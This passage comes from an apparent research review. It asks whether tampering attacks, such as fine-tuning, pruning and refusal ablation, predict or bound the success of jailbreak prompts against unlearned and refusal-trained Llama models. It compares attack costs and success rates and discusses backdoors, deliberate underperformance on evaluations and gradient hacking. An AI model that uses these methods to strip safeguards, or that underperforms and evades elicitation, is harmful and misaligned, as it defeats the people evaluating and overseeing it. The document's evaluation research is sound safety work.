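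The 25-step run may have been even longer, because its other listed settings, including two passes over the data, imply 50 steps. The figure of 128 examples may come from counting 64 examples twice, once for each pass. The longer runs could be left over from a previous stage of the project. *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, an earlier workshop paper by Che, Casper and colleagues, claimed only that 50 steps of LoRA fine-tuning were enough.

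The discrepancy remains in the July 2025 preprint, which gives both limits in its main text, and the abstract that Che and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 repeats the limit of 16 steps. It is safer to assume that the best tampering scores took up to 50 steps and 400 examples. This is still very little training, and the one-step result does not depend on the longer runs.

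### What the attacks cost

The table gives Che and colleagues' count of forward and backward passes for every attack.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR (adapted) | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Hand-written prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding-space | 600 | 600 |
| Latent-space | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
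| Fine-tuning (all three kinds) | 1–16 | 1–16 |

They conclude that tampering was more efficient than the best input-space attacks. The advantage is clearest for fine-tuning and pruning. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the embedding-space and latent-space attacks each use the equivalent of about 1,800 forward passes. That is less than the smallest GCG search, which uses about 5,140, but close to PAIR and nearly three times as much as BEAST.

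Fine-tuning took less compute than GCG, by a margin that depends on how much text each GCG pass handled. By the same count of forward passes, the factor is at least 100, since 16 fine-tuning steps are equivalent to 48 passes. That overstates the difference, because the longest runs took 50 steps and each fine-tuning pass covers a whole batch of passages. The single-step run, for example, could process up to 33,000 tokens in its one forward pass. If each of GCG's 5,120 passes handled one 150-token question, the shortest GCG search would have processed 768,000 tokens. The single fine-tuning step, including its backward pass, would then take about an eighth as much compute as that search, and a run over 400 full-length passages would take about four-fifths as much.

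The count of zero passes for the hand-written prompt excludes the time people spent writing it and revising it by hand. The counts also exclude what an attacker needs before starting, which for full fine-tuning means enough memory to hold the model, its gradients and the optimiser's running totals at once.

### The same attacks on models trained to refuse

Che and colleagues tested whether their results carried over from unlearning to refusal training. They attacked nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other people had made or released, and graded the replies to harmful requests with StrongREJECT.

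The nine models included the original and three that had received ordinary refusal training. Another had been trained to stop and refuse even after starting a harmful answer. Three used defences that also appear in the unlearning experiment: rerouting (which makes the model reply to harmful requests with incoherent text), training against perturbed activations, and TAR. The ninth was an "uncensored" version trained to comply with everything, which served as a point of comparison because it had almost no safeguards left to remove.

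The researchers measured how often each model complied with a plain request and then how much each attack raised that rate. All the safety-trained models gave way to tampering. The fine-tuning runs were short here too, with 2 to 16 steps on 16 to 64 examples, so the claim of at most 16 steps holds for this half of the study. (The benign run is less clear. The main text has it using encyclopedia articles, the appendix a collection of chatbot conversations. Conversations in which an assistant always helps might weaken refusals in a way that articles would not.)

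Che and colleagues also tested Cascade, an attack that the company Haize Labs developed and keeps private. Cascade and fine-tuning were the two most effective kinds of attack on the refusal-trained models. Cascade changes only the text the model receives, over several turns of conversation instead of one message, so it should count as prompting. Counted that way, being able to change the weights added much less here than it did for unlearned models.

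A plausible explanation for the difference is that a refusal-trained model can already produce the answer, so an attacker only has to get past the refusal, and a long conversation offers many chances to do that. With an unlearned model, getting past a refusal doesn't help unless the text also restores the suppressed knowledge. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers did not run Cascade on the unlearned models. A multi-turn attack might have narrowed some of the gaps in the main table too.

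### How far the experiment reaches

Every model in the study descends from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is small by current standards and dates from 2024. Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently. The 65 models amount to about eight independent attempts at unlearning, one for each method, because the eight checkpoints from each training run share their starting weights, their data and most of their history. Nobody repeated a method with a different random seed to see how much its gap would change. The researchers chose the settings for each method to get a high unlearning score, not to resist attack, so a developer who cared mainly about resisting tampering might have done somewhat better.

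The main experiment tested hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice biology questions. Picking the right answer from four is easier than writing out a working procedure, and an attack could restore the ability to do the first but not the second. This affects both columns of the table, but perhaps not equally, because fine-tuning may restore knowledge and harm the model's writing in the same run, while a prompt leaves the weights unchanged.

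The experiment used few attacks of either kind. GCG and AutoPrompt search for strings in much the same way, and one research team wrote the only hand-written prompt. The tampering attacks did not include refusal ablation or quantisation. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, and according to earlier work that Che and colleagues cite, it can undo some unlearning by itself. New prompts could narrow the gaps, but a prompt would have to gain 0.40 to close the gap for the rerouted model, and the best of the five tried gained 0.02.

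## Can tampering results predict which models prompts will break?

An evaluator could use tampering results in two ways to judge untried prompts. Tampering *predicts* prompt success if the models whose scores rise most under tampering are also the ones whose scores rise most with prompts. It *bounds* prompt success if it raises each model's score at least as much as any prompt does. Either can hold without the other, as four invented models show. The numbers are gains in test score.

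| Model | Best prompt | Pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.38 |

For these four models, the pruning gain predicts the prompt gain perfectly (r = 1), because the prompt gain is always twice as large. For the same reason, the pruning gain is not an upper bound on the prompt gain. The fine-tuning gain is an upper bound for all four models, but it doesn't help predict the prompt gain (r = 0). Fine-tuning produces the same gain of 0.38 in models A and D, even though A resists prompts best and D worst. Someone choosing the safest of several models needs a prediction, while an upper bound is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a model could be dangerous.

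### Eleven attacks, three patterns

Che and colleagues asked whether their eleven attacks really measure eleven different weaknesses. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that account for most of the variation in a large table. Their table had a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each attack, and the entry A_ij was the rise in WMDP-Bio accuracy that attack j produced in model i. They centred the data, which normally means subtracting each column's average, and multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score u_i:

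B_ij = √u_i × (A_ij − average of column j).

Variance depends on squares, so taking the square root of each model's score makes its influence proportional to that score. The best rerouted model (0.96) counts more than ten times as much as the best TAR model (0.09), so models that can no longer write have little effect on the result.

The first component is a set of eleven weights, one per attack, chosen so that the weighted sum of a row varies as much as possible from model to model. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first three components explained 89% of the variation. If the attacks were unrelated and equally variable, three components would explain about 3/11, or 27%.

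Che and colleagues take this to suggest that the attacks work through related mechanisms. In a talk about the same experiment, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) described the result as some evidence that the attacks exploit common neural circuitry. That reading has several problems.

The first component, which is the largest pattern in the data, separates the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks (LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers) from the other nine. If one weakness lay behind all eleven attacks, this component should give them all weights of the same sign. In their appendix, Che and colleagues even conclude something close to the opposite of the single-weakness view, that tampering attacks probe models through different mechanisms from prompts.

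The columns also vary by very different amounts. Among the best checkpoints, tampering raised several scores by 0.40 or more, while prompts raised none by more than 0.14. The paper mentions centring the data but not rescaling it. As an invented example, suppose the standard deviation of the gains across models was 0.15 for each of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks and 0.04 for each of the other nine. Three components would then explain about 78% of the variation even if all eleven attacks were unrelated, so 89% is less striking than the comparison with 27% suggests.

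Attacks can succeed on the same models without working in the same way. The eight checkpoints from each training run differ in how much knowledge the run had suppressed by that point, and when little was suppressed, any attack has little to restore. This alone could make the gains from different attacks correlate.

### Which tampering attacks track prompts

For predicting which models prompts will break, how a tampering attack works matters less than how well its results correlate with those of prompt attacks. Che and colleagues plotted each model's gain under a tampering attack against its gain under the best of five prompt attacks, and weighted the correlation by unlearning score. Embedding-space attacks, latent-space attacks, pruning and benign fine-tuning all tended to work better on models where prompts also worked better. Adversarial fine-tuning correlated less well with prompt success.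 When they grouped attacks by how similar their results were, pruning and benign fine-tuning were grouped near the prompt attacks that need no gradients. LoRA and full fine-tuning are nearly the same procedure, but their results were less alike than those of prompt and latent-space attacks.

It may seem odd that the weaker attacks predict better. A plausible reason is that pruning and benign fine-tuning disturb the model without aiming at the suppressed knowledge, so they measure how firmly the suppression holds. Adversarial fine-tuning restores most of the knowledge in nearly every model, which leaves little difference between firm and flimsy suppression. The tuned attacks of Hossain and colleagues show the same ceiling for refusal training. Every model of 7 to 8 billion parameters without an added defence reached a worst-case StrongREJECT score between 0.86 and 0.90, so the test could hardly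 rank them. (They ran no prompt attacks, so their results don't test prediction directly.)

The best predictor of how well a prompt attack worked was usually another prompt attack. The five prompt attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, and their correlations with tampering attacks were generally weaker. An evaluator who has already run several prompt attacks therefore needs to know whether tampering results add any predictive information.

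### Sixty-five checkpoints are not sixty-five cases

The published correlations have p-values near zero, which would normally mean that chance is a very unlikely explanation. But Che and colleagues warn in a footnote that their data points are not independent and that they use the p-values only for geometric intuition. This warning deserves more prominence, because without independence the correlations are weaker evidence than the p-values suggest.

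The 65 models come from only about eight training runs, as noted above. A standard approximation for clustered data gives the number of independent cases as

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of data points, m the number in each cluster and ρ how strongly members of a cluster resemble each other. With n = 65, m = 8 and ρ = 0.9, the 65 checkpoints are worth about 9 independent models. With ρ = 0.5 they are worth about 14.

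If 65 independent models showed a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.29 to 0.66. With 8 independent models, it would run from about −0.32 to 0.89, so the true correlation could be negative.

Across the six fluent models from the main results, one per method, the gain from the best tampering attack and the gain from the best prompt have a correlation of about 0.47. This positive correlation depends on ELM, the model on which both kinds of attack gained most. Without ELM, the correlation is about −0.65, and a researcher who had left it out would have reported that models more vulnerable to tampering tend to be less vulnerable to prompts. Five or six models are too few to support either figure.

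### Does tampering improve a forecast?

Che and colleagues then tested prediction while accounting for the clusters. They fitted linear regressions, which estimate one quantity as a weighted sum of others. They used a model's gains under a few chosen attacks to predict the largest gain that any input-space attack achieves on it. For this test they added a sixth input-space attack, a private one from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

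They held out one whole unlearning method at a time. To test the forecast for ELM, for example, they fitted the regression only on models from the other methods, then applied it to all the ELM models. Had they held out single checkpoints instead, the regression could have been fitted on ELM's sixth checkpoint and tested on its seventh, which would be nearly the same model. Holding out the whole method better matches the position of an evaluator who receives a new model and doesn't know how its developer trained it. In the main comparison, they also held out one input-space attack at a time, so that the regression could not use it as a predictor.

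With four predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised r from 0.77 to 0.83. The appendix describes the improvement in terms of R², the share of variation that a forecast accounts for, and puts it at 0.05 to 0.1. (The graph behind the figures 0.77 and 0.83 also plots R², so they may be values of R² instead of r. The improvement is modest either way.)

Even this modest improvement is partly due to how they made the comparison. For each number of predictors, they report the best result from any combination of prompt attacks and the best result from any combination of all attacks. The second set of combinations includes the first, so its best result cannot be lower. With one of the six prompt attacks held out, there are 5 ways to choose four predictors from the remaining prompt attacks and 330 ways from all eleven remaining attacks. The best of 330 combinations will usually beat the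 best of 5, even if the extra attacks carry no information.

The paper's list of the five best three-attack combinations has a similar problem. All five include at least one tampering attack, but so do 200 of the 220 possible combinations of three from the twelve attacks. Five combinations drawn at random would all include a tampering attack about 62% of the time.

The best combination of three attacks (BEAST, PAIR and the embedding-space attack) had a typical prediction error of about 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points of accuracy. (The paper prints a percent sign after 0.045, but an error that small would not fit its R² values.) The best prompts raised the main eight models' accuracy by only 1 to 14 points, so an error of 4.5 points could make a resistant model look moderately vulnerable, although Che and colleagues call such forecasts very accurate.

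Adding tampering results did not consistently improve predictions in the average case, where the regression predicts each input-space attack separately. Che and colleagues suggest that prompt attacks are so alike that they already predict each other well. They also argue that their test understates the value of tampering for the worst case. GCG and AutoPrompt, the two strongest prompt attacks, correlate at 0.88, so holding out one still leaves a similar attack among the predictors, whereas a truly new attack might have no close match. That is a fair point, but such an attack might resemble the known tampering attacks even less than it resembles the known prompt attacks, and a regression on existing attacks cannot rule this out.

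### A private attack, another biology test and refusal training

The UK AI Security Institute's attack also allowed a more demanding test, because the authors outside the institute didn't know how it worked and so could not have fitted their tampering attacks to it. Its success correlated less strongly with tampering results than the success of the five published attacks did. The results of pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated with it, and fine-tuning usually raised the score at least as much as the institute's attack did.

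Tampering results predicted success on a new task less well than success with a new attack. The institute also had its own test of hazardous biology, separate from WMDP-Bio. Models that scored higher on one tended to score higher on the other (r = 0.64), so tampering success on WMDP-Bio could seem to predict scores on the institute's test only because the two tests were related. To remove this effect, Che and colleagues predicted each model's score on the institute's test from its WMDP-Bio score, subtracted the prediction, and checked whether tampering success on WMDP-Bio correlated with the remainder. The correlations were weak except for pruning and benign fine-tuning. They conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks without being informative about new tasks. This is a serious limitation for an evaluator, since WMDP-Bio is only a proxy for the tasks that would cause harm.

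The researchers found no clear correlation between tampering and the five prompt attacks across the nine refusal-trained and uncensored models. With only nine models, the test could detect only a strong correlation, since r would have to exceed about 0.67 to reach the usual significance threshold even if the models were independent. Three components explained 96% of the variation in attack success, but a table with nine rows has at most eight components.

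Tampering results did correlate with Cascade results, which is encouraging because a multi-turn attack differs more from the tampering tests than a single prompt does. However, one of the nine models may account for much of the correlation. The uncensored model complied with almost everything before any attack, so neither Cascade nor fine-tuning could raise its compliance much, while the other eight had plenty of room to rise. A single point far below the others on both measures can produce a positive correlation even if the other eight show none.

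### Larger samples and contrary cases

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) comes closest to repeating the test. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues ran six prompt attacks on 33 open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, using 300 harmful requests. For each request they tried 727 prompts and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. They then checked whether three tests that take little compute could predict the result: an embedding-space attack, prefilling (starting the model's answer with a few compliant words) and making the harmful request directly.

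The embedding-space attack predicted the success of prompt attacks well, which supports Che and colleagues' finding on a wider range of models. But plain requests better predicted how models from different families would rank. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.94 for plain requests and at most 0.90 for the other two tests. Plain requests took about one second of computing per request, compared with five for the embedding-space attack and 1,731 for the six prompt attacks together.

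So an evaluator who wants to rank refusal-trained models may not need the weights. But the embedding-space attack ranked models better when the researchers used fewer than 50 requests. It also gave a better idea of how much two models differed, because most models complied with fewer than 5% of plain requests. About a dozen of the 33 models were checkpoints that Beyer and colleagues trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the sample is less varied than 33 unrelated models would be.

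Plain questions seem to be less useful for predicting which unlearned models prompts will break. Across the eight methods in Che and colleagues' main results, the correlation between the score after unlearning and the score under the best prompt is only about 0.2. ELM had the lowest score before the attacks and the second-highest under prompts. Eight models provide only weak evidence, but the result makes sense. A refusal-trained model that is close to complying will sometimes comply with a plain request, but when an unlearned model is guessing, its answers don't show how close it is to breaking.

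Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that jailbreaks which worked better as prompts also tended to work better when incorporated into fine-tuning, though the researchers caution that they had few data points. They compared attacks on the same model, so the result can help someone choose an attack but doesn't show which of two models is easier to break.

Tampering results most clearly fail to predict which models prompts will break when a model's defence is aimed at one kind of attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two defences designed to withstand fine-tuning, TAR and SEAM. SEAM trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its general abilities. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in the BeaverTails benchmark for which each version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced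 a harmful answer.

| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |

Training against fine-tuning did little to protect the SEAM model from refusal ablation, so resistance to one kind of tampering does not necessarily predict resistance even to another kind. It also does not necessarily predict resistance to prompts, since SEAM was much less resistant than TAR to ablation but slightly more resistant to prefilling. Kuo and colleagues gave the attacker an advantage in the ablation tests by trying up to 96 versions per request and counting a success if any worked, while they tried only one fixed prefill. That could explain much of the difference between the last two columns, but not the large difference between SEAM and TAR under ablation.

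A model can also resist tampering and still be open to a prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about hazardous biology from the training data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, while other defences usually fail within a few hundred. Yet they could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a prompt that supplies the ability doesn't show that the model possessed it, so the fine-tuning result was right about what the weights contained, even though it didn't predict what a user with a search engine could get the model to do.

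### Do prompts and tampering act on the same parts of a model?

If a jailbreak and a tampering attack disable the same internal process, we have a reason to expect the results of one to predict the results of the other on untested models. Researchers have looked for such a process mainly in refusal, where they can compare how a prompt changes the activations with how refusal ablation changes them.

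Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, compared prompt attacks with refusal ablation in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how four prompt attacks shifted the activations on harmful requests when the jailbreak succeeded. The shifts pointed in much the same direction as the shift from refusal ablation. To test whether these shifts made the jailbreaks work, the researchers reran the prompts while holding the activations along the refusal direction at their usual value for harmful requests. Most of the jailbreaks then failed. They also trained models to refuse while the refusal direction was ablated, which made them more resistant to prompt attacks.

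This is the strongest evidence of a shared mechanism, because Yu and colleagues intervened on the model instead of only comparing success rates. But it links prompts with refusal ablation, and the link doesn't seem to extend to fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including a Llama model with this defence, and the best tampering attack still raised all of them above 0.74 on StrongREJECT.

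Later work suggests that jailbreak prompts don't all affect models in the same way. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful, and adversarial fine-tuning also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. For those jailbreaks, prompting and fine-tuning do seem to work similarly. *HARC* (2026) compared three jailbreaks. One that assigned the model a persona suppressed only the refusal signal, PAIR suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and one that disguised the request as code suppressed both. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that other researchers have found several independent refusal directions within one model. A tampering attack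 that removes one direction may therefore approximate some prompts well and others poorly.

Fine-tuning attacks can also differ from one another. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways, with ten examples each. One set paired harmful requests with compliant answers, and the other taught the model a new identity. Both raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from about 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale. But the first attack weakened the signal in the upper layers that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, while the second left it almost intact.

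The first of these results seems to conflict with the finding by Zhao and colleagues that adversarial fine-tuning barely changes the harmfulness signal, but the two teams may have measured different things. Leong and colleagues read the activations at the very end of the prompt, which Zhao and colleagues found reflect the decision to refuse rather than the judgement of harm. The first attack may therefore have weakened mostly a refusal signal.

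These mechanism studies all concern refusal, but the correlations that Che and colleagues found come mostly from unlearning, and restoring an unlearned model's knowledge may not involve a refusal direction at all. The evidence that prompts and ablation share a mechanism is therefore strongest for refusal, where tampering was not clearly better than a plain request at ranking models.

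## Do fine-tuning attacks set an upper limit on what prompts can do?

Che and colleagues also asked whether fine-tuning brings out at least as much as prompts do. For each of their 65 unlearned models, they took the better of two fine-tuning attacks on biology papers (LoRA and full fine-tuning) and compared it with the best of the five input-space attacks. Fine-tuning matched or beat the prompts on 64 models. They suggest that evaluators could therefore use fine-tuning to make a conservative estimate of a model's vulnerability to prompts, meaning one that errs on the high side. (One line of their introduction has fine-tuning over-estimating a model's *robustness*, which reverses the meaning and must be a slip.)

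They made similar comparisons in their other experiments:

| Models | Prompt attacks | Models on which fine-tuning did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| 65 unlearned | Best of five published attacks | 64 |
| 65 unlearned | Private attack from the UK AI Security Institute | 60 |
| 9 refusal-trained or uncensored | Best of five published attacks | 8 |
| 9 refusal-trained or uncensored | Cascade, a private multi-turn attack | No general lead |

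The institute's attack beat fine-tuning on five models, while the five published attacks together had beaten it on only one. The institute's attack is also the closest thing in the unlearning experiment to an unforeseen attack, so 5 in 65 (8%) is probably a better guide than 1 in 65 (under 2%) to how often new prompts will beat fine-tuning. Fine-tuning stays ahead of all six attacks on 59 or 60 models, depending on whether the model on which the published attacks won is one of the five. Adding more prompt attacks can only lower that number, unless somebody improves the fine-tuning too.

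The count of 64 is for LoRA and full fine-tuning together. Che and colleagues tried four configurations of each, so "the better of two" may mean the best of eight runs. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model only once can expect more exceptions.

The 65 models also come from about eight training runs, so they are not 65 independent tests. Suppose each unlearning method counts as one trial, and the limit held for all eight. A limit that fails for 31% of methods would still hold in all eight trials about 5% of the time.

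### Why the pattern is not a guarantee

Write p for the best score from the prompts somebody has tried on a model, and P for the best score any prompt could reach. Write f for the best score from the fine-tuning runs somebody has tried, and F for the best score any change to the weights could reach. Then

p ≤ P and f ≤ F.

In the experiment, f ≥ p on most models. This doesn't imply f ≥ P, which an evaluator would need in order to use f as an upper limit on what prompts can do. A person with the weights could in principle do at least as well as any prompt (F ≥ P), but a fine-tuning run, like a prompt, gives only a lower bound, so f may be well below F. In the repeated attacks on TAR, changing only the random seed could turn a failed run into a successful one.

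F would be a true upper limit, but it wouldn't be useful because it would be close to a perfect score for every model. With enough training, someone could teach the answers to almost any model, including one that never knew them. Evaluators keep fine-tuning runs short partly to avoid this, but a short run is more likely to stop before it has recovered everything the model already knew.

The experiment also provides the least evidence about the situation in which the limit would be most useful, which is when fine-tuning recovers little of the lost score. On the six unlearned models that could still write normally, fine-tuning easily beat prompts because it restored most of the lost score, but a limit that high does little to narrow the estimate of what prompts can do. On the rerouted model, for example, the limit was a gain of about 0.40, and the best prompt found gained 0.02.

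The limit would be reassuring to an evaluator who found that fine-tuning recovered almost nothing and wanted to know whether a prompt could recover more. Among the eight methods, only TAR produced a model suppressed that strongly, and that model had lost its fluency. The count of 64 therefore comes mostly from models that no evaluator would call safe based on a fine-tuning test.

### Models with nothing to restore

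On the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where nothing had been suppressed, prompts scored 0.75 and tampering scored 0.71. This model is not one of the 65, so the count of 64 does not reflect this failure. On a test of 1,000 questions, a difference of 0.04 is about two standard errors if the errors are independent, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. The prompts also had the advantage of being developed on multiple-choice questions. This matters more here than elsewhere, because a prompt could improve how the model handled the test format even when there was no lost knowledge to recover.

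The exception among the nine models in the refusal experiment was the uncensored one, which had almost no refusals for fine-tuning to remove.

Both cases would make sense if fine-tuning is good at undoing suppression but not especially good at improving an unsuppressed model. On the original model, prompts added 0.05 and tampering added 0.01. If prompts always added 0.05, and fine-tuning always restored the full loss plus 0.01, fine-tuning would lead whenever suppression had hidden more than 0.04. Two exceptions are too few to confirm this, and prompts did not consistently add 0.05 to the unlearned models. The earliest checkpoints from each unlearning run would be a good place to look for more exceptions, because they had usually lost the least.

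If the explanation is right, a developer who tests a new model for an ability that nobody has tried to suppress should not treat a fine-tuning score as a ceiling. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives another reason for caution: training a model to imitate people can hold it back. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. A model fine-tuned on human demonstrations might learn to check less often, even if frequent checking suits it better.

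Fine-tuning doesn't reliably set an upper limit when a model is suppressing a behavior, either. Eight of the nine models in the refusal experiment had refusals to remove, yet fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade. Che and colleagues attribute this to Cascade's strength and its use of several turns, while they tested their tampered models with single messages. Longer fine-tuning runs might have beaten Cascade, but an evaluator has no way to know how much fine-tuning would be enough to match an attack that doesn't exist yet.

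### Casper's safety case for closed models

In the 2025 talk on tampering attacks, Casper argued that resistance to few-shot fine-tuning (fine-tuning on a small number of examples) could be the basis of a safety case for closed models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Casper's reasoning is roughly that if a model has a harmful ability, fine-tuning brings it out at least as well as any other method. So if few-shot fine-tuning brings out very little, no prompt will bring out much either.

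Casper made a weaker claim for open-weight models, that resistance to few-shot fine-tuning could support only an argument that the new model is probably no worse than existing alternatives. This makes sense, because anyone with the weights can keep training long after the evaluator has stopped.

The reasoning is valid, so the case depends on its two premises. Casper's observation that current models are highly vulnerable to fine-tuning counts against the premise that fine-tuning brings out little. Casper put the best available resistance at something like dozens of fine-tuning examples. This safety case could therefore apply to very few models today, which is why Casper presented tamper resistance as a research goal.

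Developers' own results can make the premise look easier to satisfy than it is. Hossain and colleagues, citing a review by Casper and others, note that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other teams attack similar defences, the best resist only several hundred steps. A safety case that relied on the developer's figure could overstate resistance by a factor of ten or more.

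The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data are better candidates, except that they can still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt. Adding representation rerouting to a filtered model reduced this weakness, and combining filtering, rerouting and training against perturbed activations gave the strongest tamper resistance in the study. A safety case for such a model would need separate evidence about prompts that supply hazardous information.

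Casper's other observation supports the premise that fine-tuning does at least as well as any other method. Casper described this observation as an empirical finding and extended it even to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The counts from Che and colleagues support the claim for unlearned models, but Cascade, from the same paper, is a counterexample.

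*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy et al., 2024) uses cryptographic techniques to build backdoors that an evaluator without the trigger cannot activate, even with full white-box access. It also presents evidence that the backdoors withstand state-of-the-art removal methods. Anyone who knows the trigger can activate the behaviour with a prompt, so a prompt can succeed where white-box testing fails. However, someone has to build such a backdoor deliberately, and ordinary refusal training or unlearning gives no reason to expect one. The result therefore matters much more when testing a model from an untrusted source than when a developer tests its own model.

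A comment on *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* makes the related point that removing an ordinary backdoor by fine-tuning may require knowing the trigger, because the training has to include the situation in which the model misbehaves.

Redwood Research describes three conditions that must hold for fine-tuning to set an upper limit on what a model will do in use. If the model underperforms on the test, it must also underperform on the training examples, or the training has nothing to correct. The training must penalise the underperformance, and the optimisation must remove it. Each condition can fail for ordinary reasons. If ten dangerous tasks are split evenly between training and testing, a model might hold back on only one, and that one might be in the test half. The people writing the demonstrations might be worse at the task than the model. An evaluator might be able to collect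 only a handful of demonstrations. A future model might also learn things over a long session that training on examples can't reproduce.

A more exotic possibility is gradient hacking, in which a model influences its own training so that fine-tuning fails to change it. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues that current models would find this hard. TAR's developers could adjust every weight directly and choose the training data and method, yet other people still undid the result by fine-tuning. A model trying to protect itself would have fewer options because it could act only through its own activations and outputs. This matters in practice because, according to a comment on the post, a recent safety case already uses fine-tuning to set an upper limit on how well a model can recognize its own writing.

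The post treats the failure of tamper-resistant training as a reason to trust fine-tuning as a measurement. That reason would weaken if researchers succeeded in making models resistant, as Casper wants, because it would then be more plausible that a model has an ability that fine-tuning misses.

### Defences aimed at fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM to see whether an attacker could get around them without fine-tuning. They used refusal ablation and prefilling on small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and on larger Llama models. They report that attack success rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. (One starting figure was higher. The TAR model gave harmful answers to 29% of the requests in a benchmark called HarmBench with no attack at all.)

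Most of the increase came from refusal ablation, which changes the weights, so that range is weak evidence that prompts broke models that fine-tuning could not. Prefilling is an input-space attack because it supplies only text. On the SEAM and TAR versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prefilling alone raised the attack success rate by at most 9 percentage points on any of three benchmarks, and it slightly lowered the rate for the TAR version on HarmBench.

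Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned models with the same defences, so their results can be used to check whether prompts exceeded fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on BeaverTails for versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ART, which Kuo and colleagues propose, trains a model to stay safe after refusal ablation.

| Defence | Fine-tuning | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 99 |
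| SEAM | 73 | 98 |
| TAR | 50 | 83 |
| ART | 77 | 65 |
| SEAM and ART | 74 | 78 |
| TAR and ART | 43 | 67 |

On the same benchmark, prefilling succeeded on 6% of requests against SEAM and 9% against TAR, far below fine-tuning's 73% and 50%, so Kuo and colleagues did not show that prompts can exceed the limit. The comparison is rough because they graded the prefilled answers with one model and the answers in this table with another. The choice of grader may matter a lot, since refusal ablation scored 26% against TAR in the first set of results and 83% in the second. But raising the prefilling figure for TAR in the same proportion would still give only about 29%. A more serious limitation is that they tried only one fixed prefill, which is a weak test of what prompts can do.

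In the table, refusal ablation beat fine-tuning on the undefended model and both defended ones, so fine-tuning was not the strongest tampering attack. The comparison was uneven, however, because only a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, and ablation had up to 96 attempts at each request in the main tests. A single version of the ablation attack, chosen in advance on other requests, succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests against SEAM but only 6% against TAR, so the attack relied heavily on repeated attempts against TAR. The TAR figures also call for caution because two tables that should agree give different results for ablation on HarmBench, 33% and 77%.

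Refusal ablation doesn't set a reliable limit either. On a small Qwen model with SEAM, prefilling succeeded on 34% of requests and ablation on 16%. An evaluator who had used ablation as the tampering test would have underestimated the success rate of a simple text attack by about half. Combining attacks didn't always help. On another benchmark, AdvBench, adding a prefill to ablation lowered success from 96% to 88% for SEAM and from 62% to 43% for TAR. An evaluator looking for the worst case should run the attacks both separately and together, and keep the highest score.

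*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop study, tested three models against attacks that need no training. The models were one with a defence of the same kind as SEAM, one with safety built into its pre-training, and Qwen3.5-9B. One set of attacks combined a malicious system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) with a prefilled answer, and the other used refusal ablation. The rate of harmful answers rose substantially. The study calls both sets "training-free tampering", but the first changes only text, so it is an input-space attack in the sense used here.

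The study is more relevant to the limit than its title suggests because its text attack went further than a fixed prefill. It would contradict the limit only if fine-tuning the same models elicited less than the text attack did, and the study can't show this because it compared only attacks without training. A safer conclusion is that a model's resistance to fine-tuning doesn't measure its resistance to attacks in general.

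### When developers train for the test

Some defences fail even against fine-tuning once the attacker knows how they work. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning and found two strategies. In the first, which TAR uses, the developer shapes the model so that training on harmful examples makes little progress. In the second, which SEAM uses, harmful training succeeds but ruins the model's general abilities, so the attacker ends up with a useless model.

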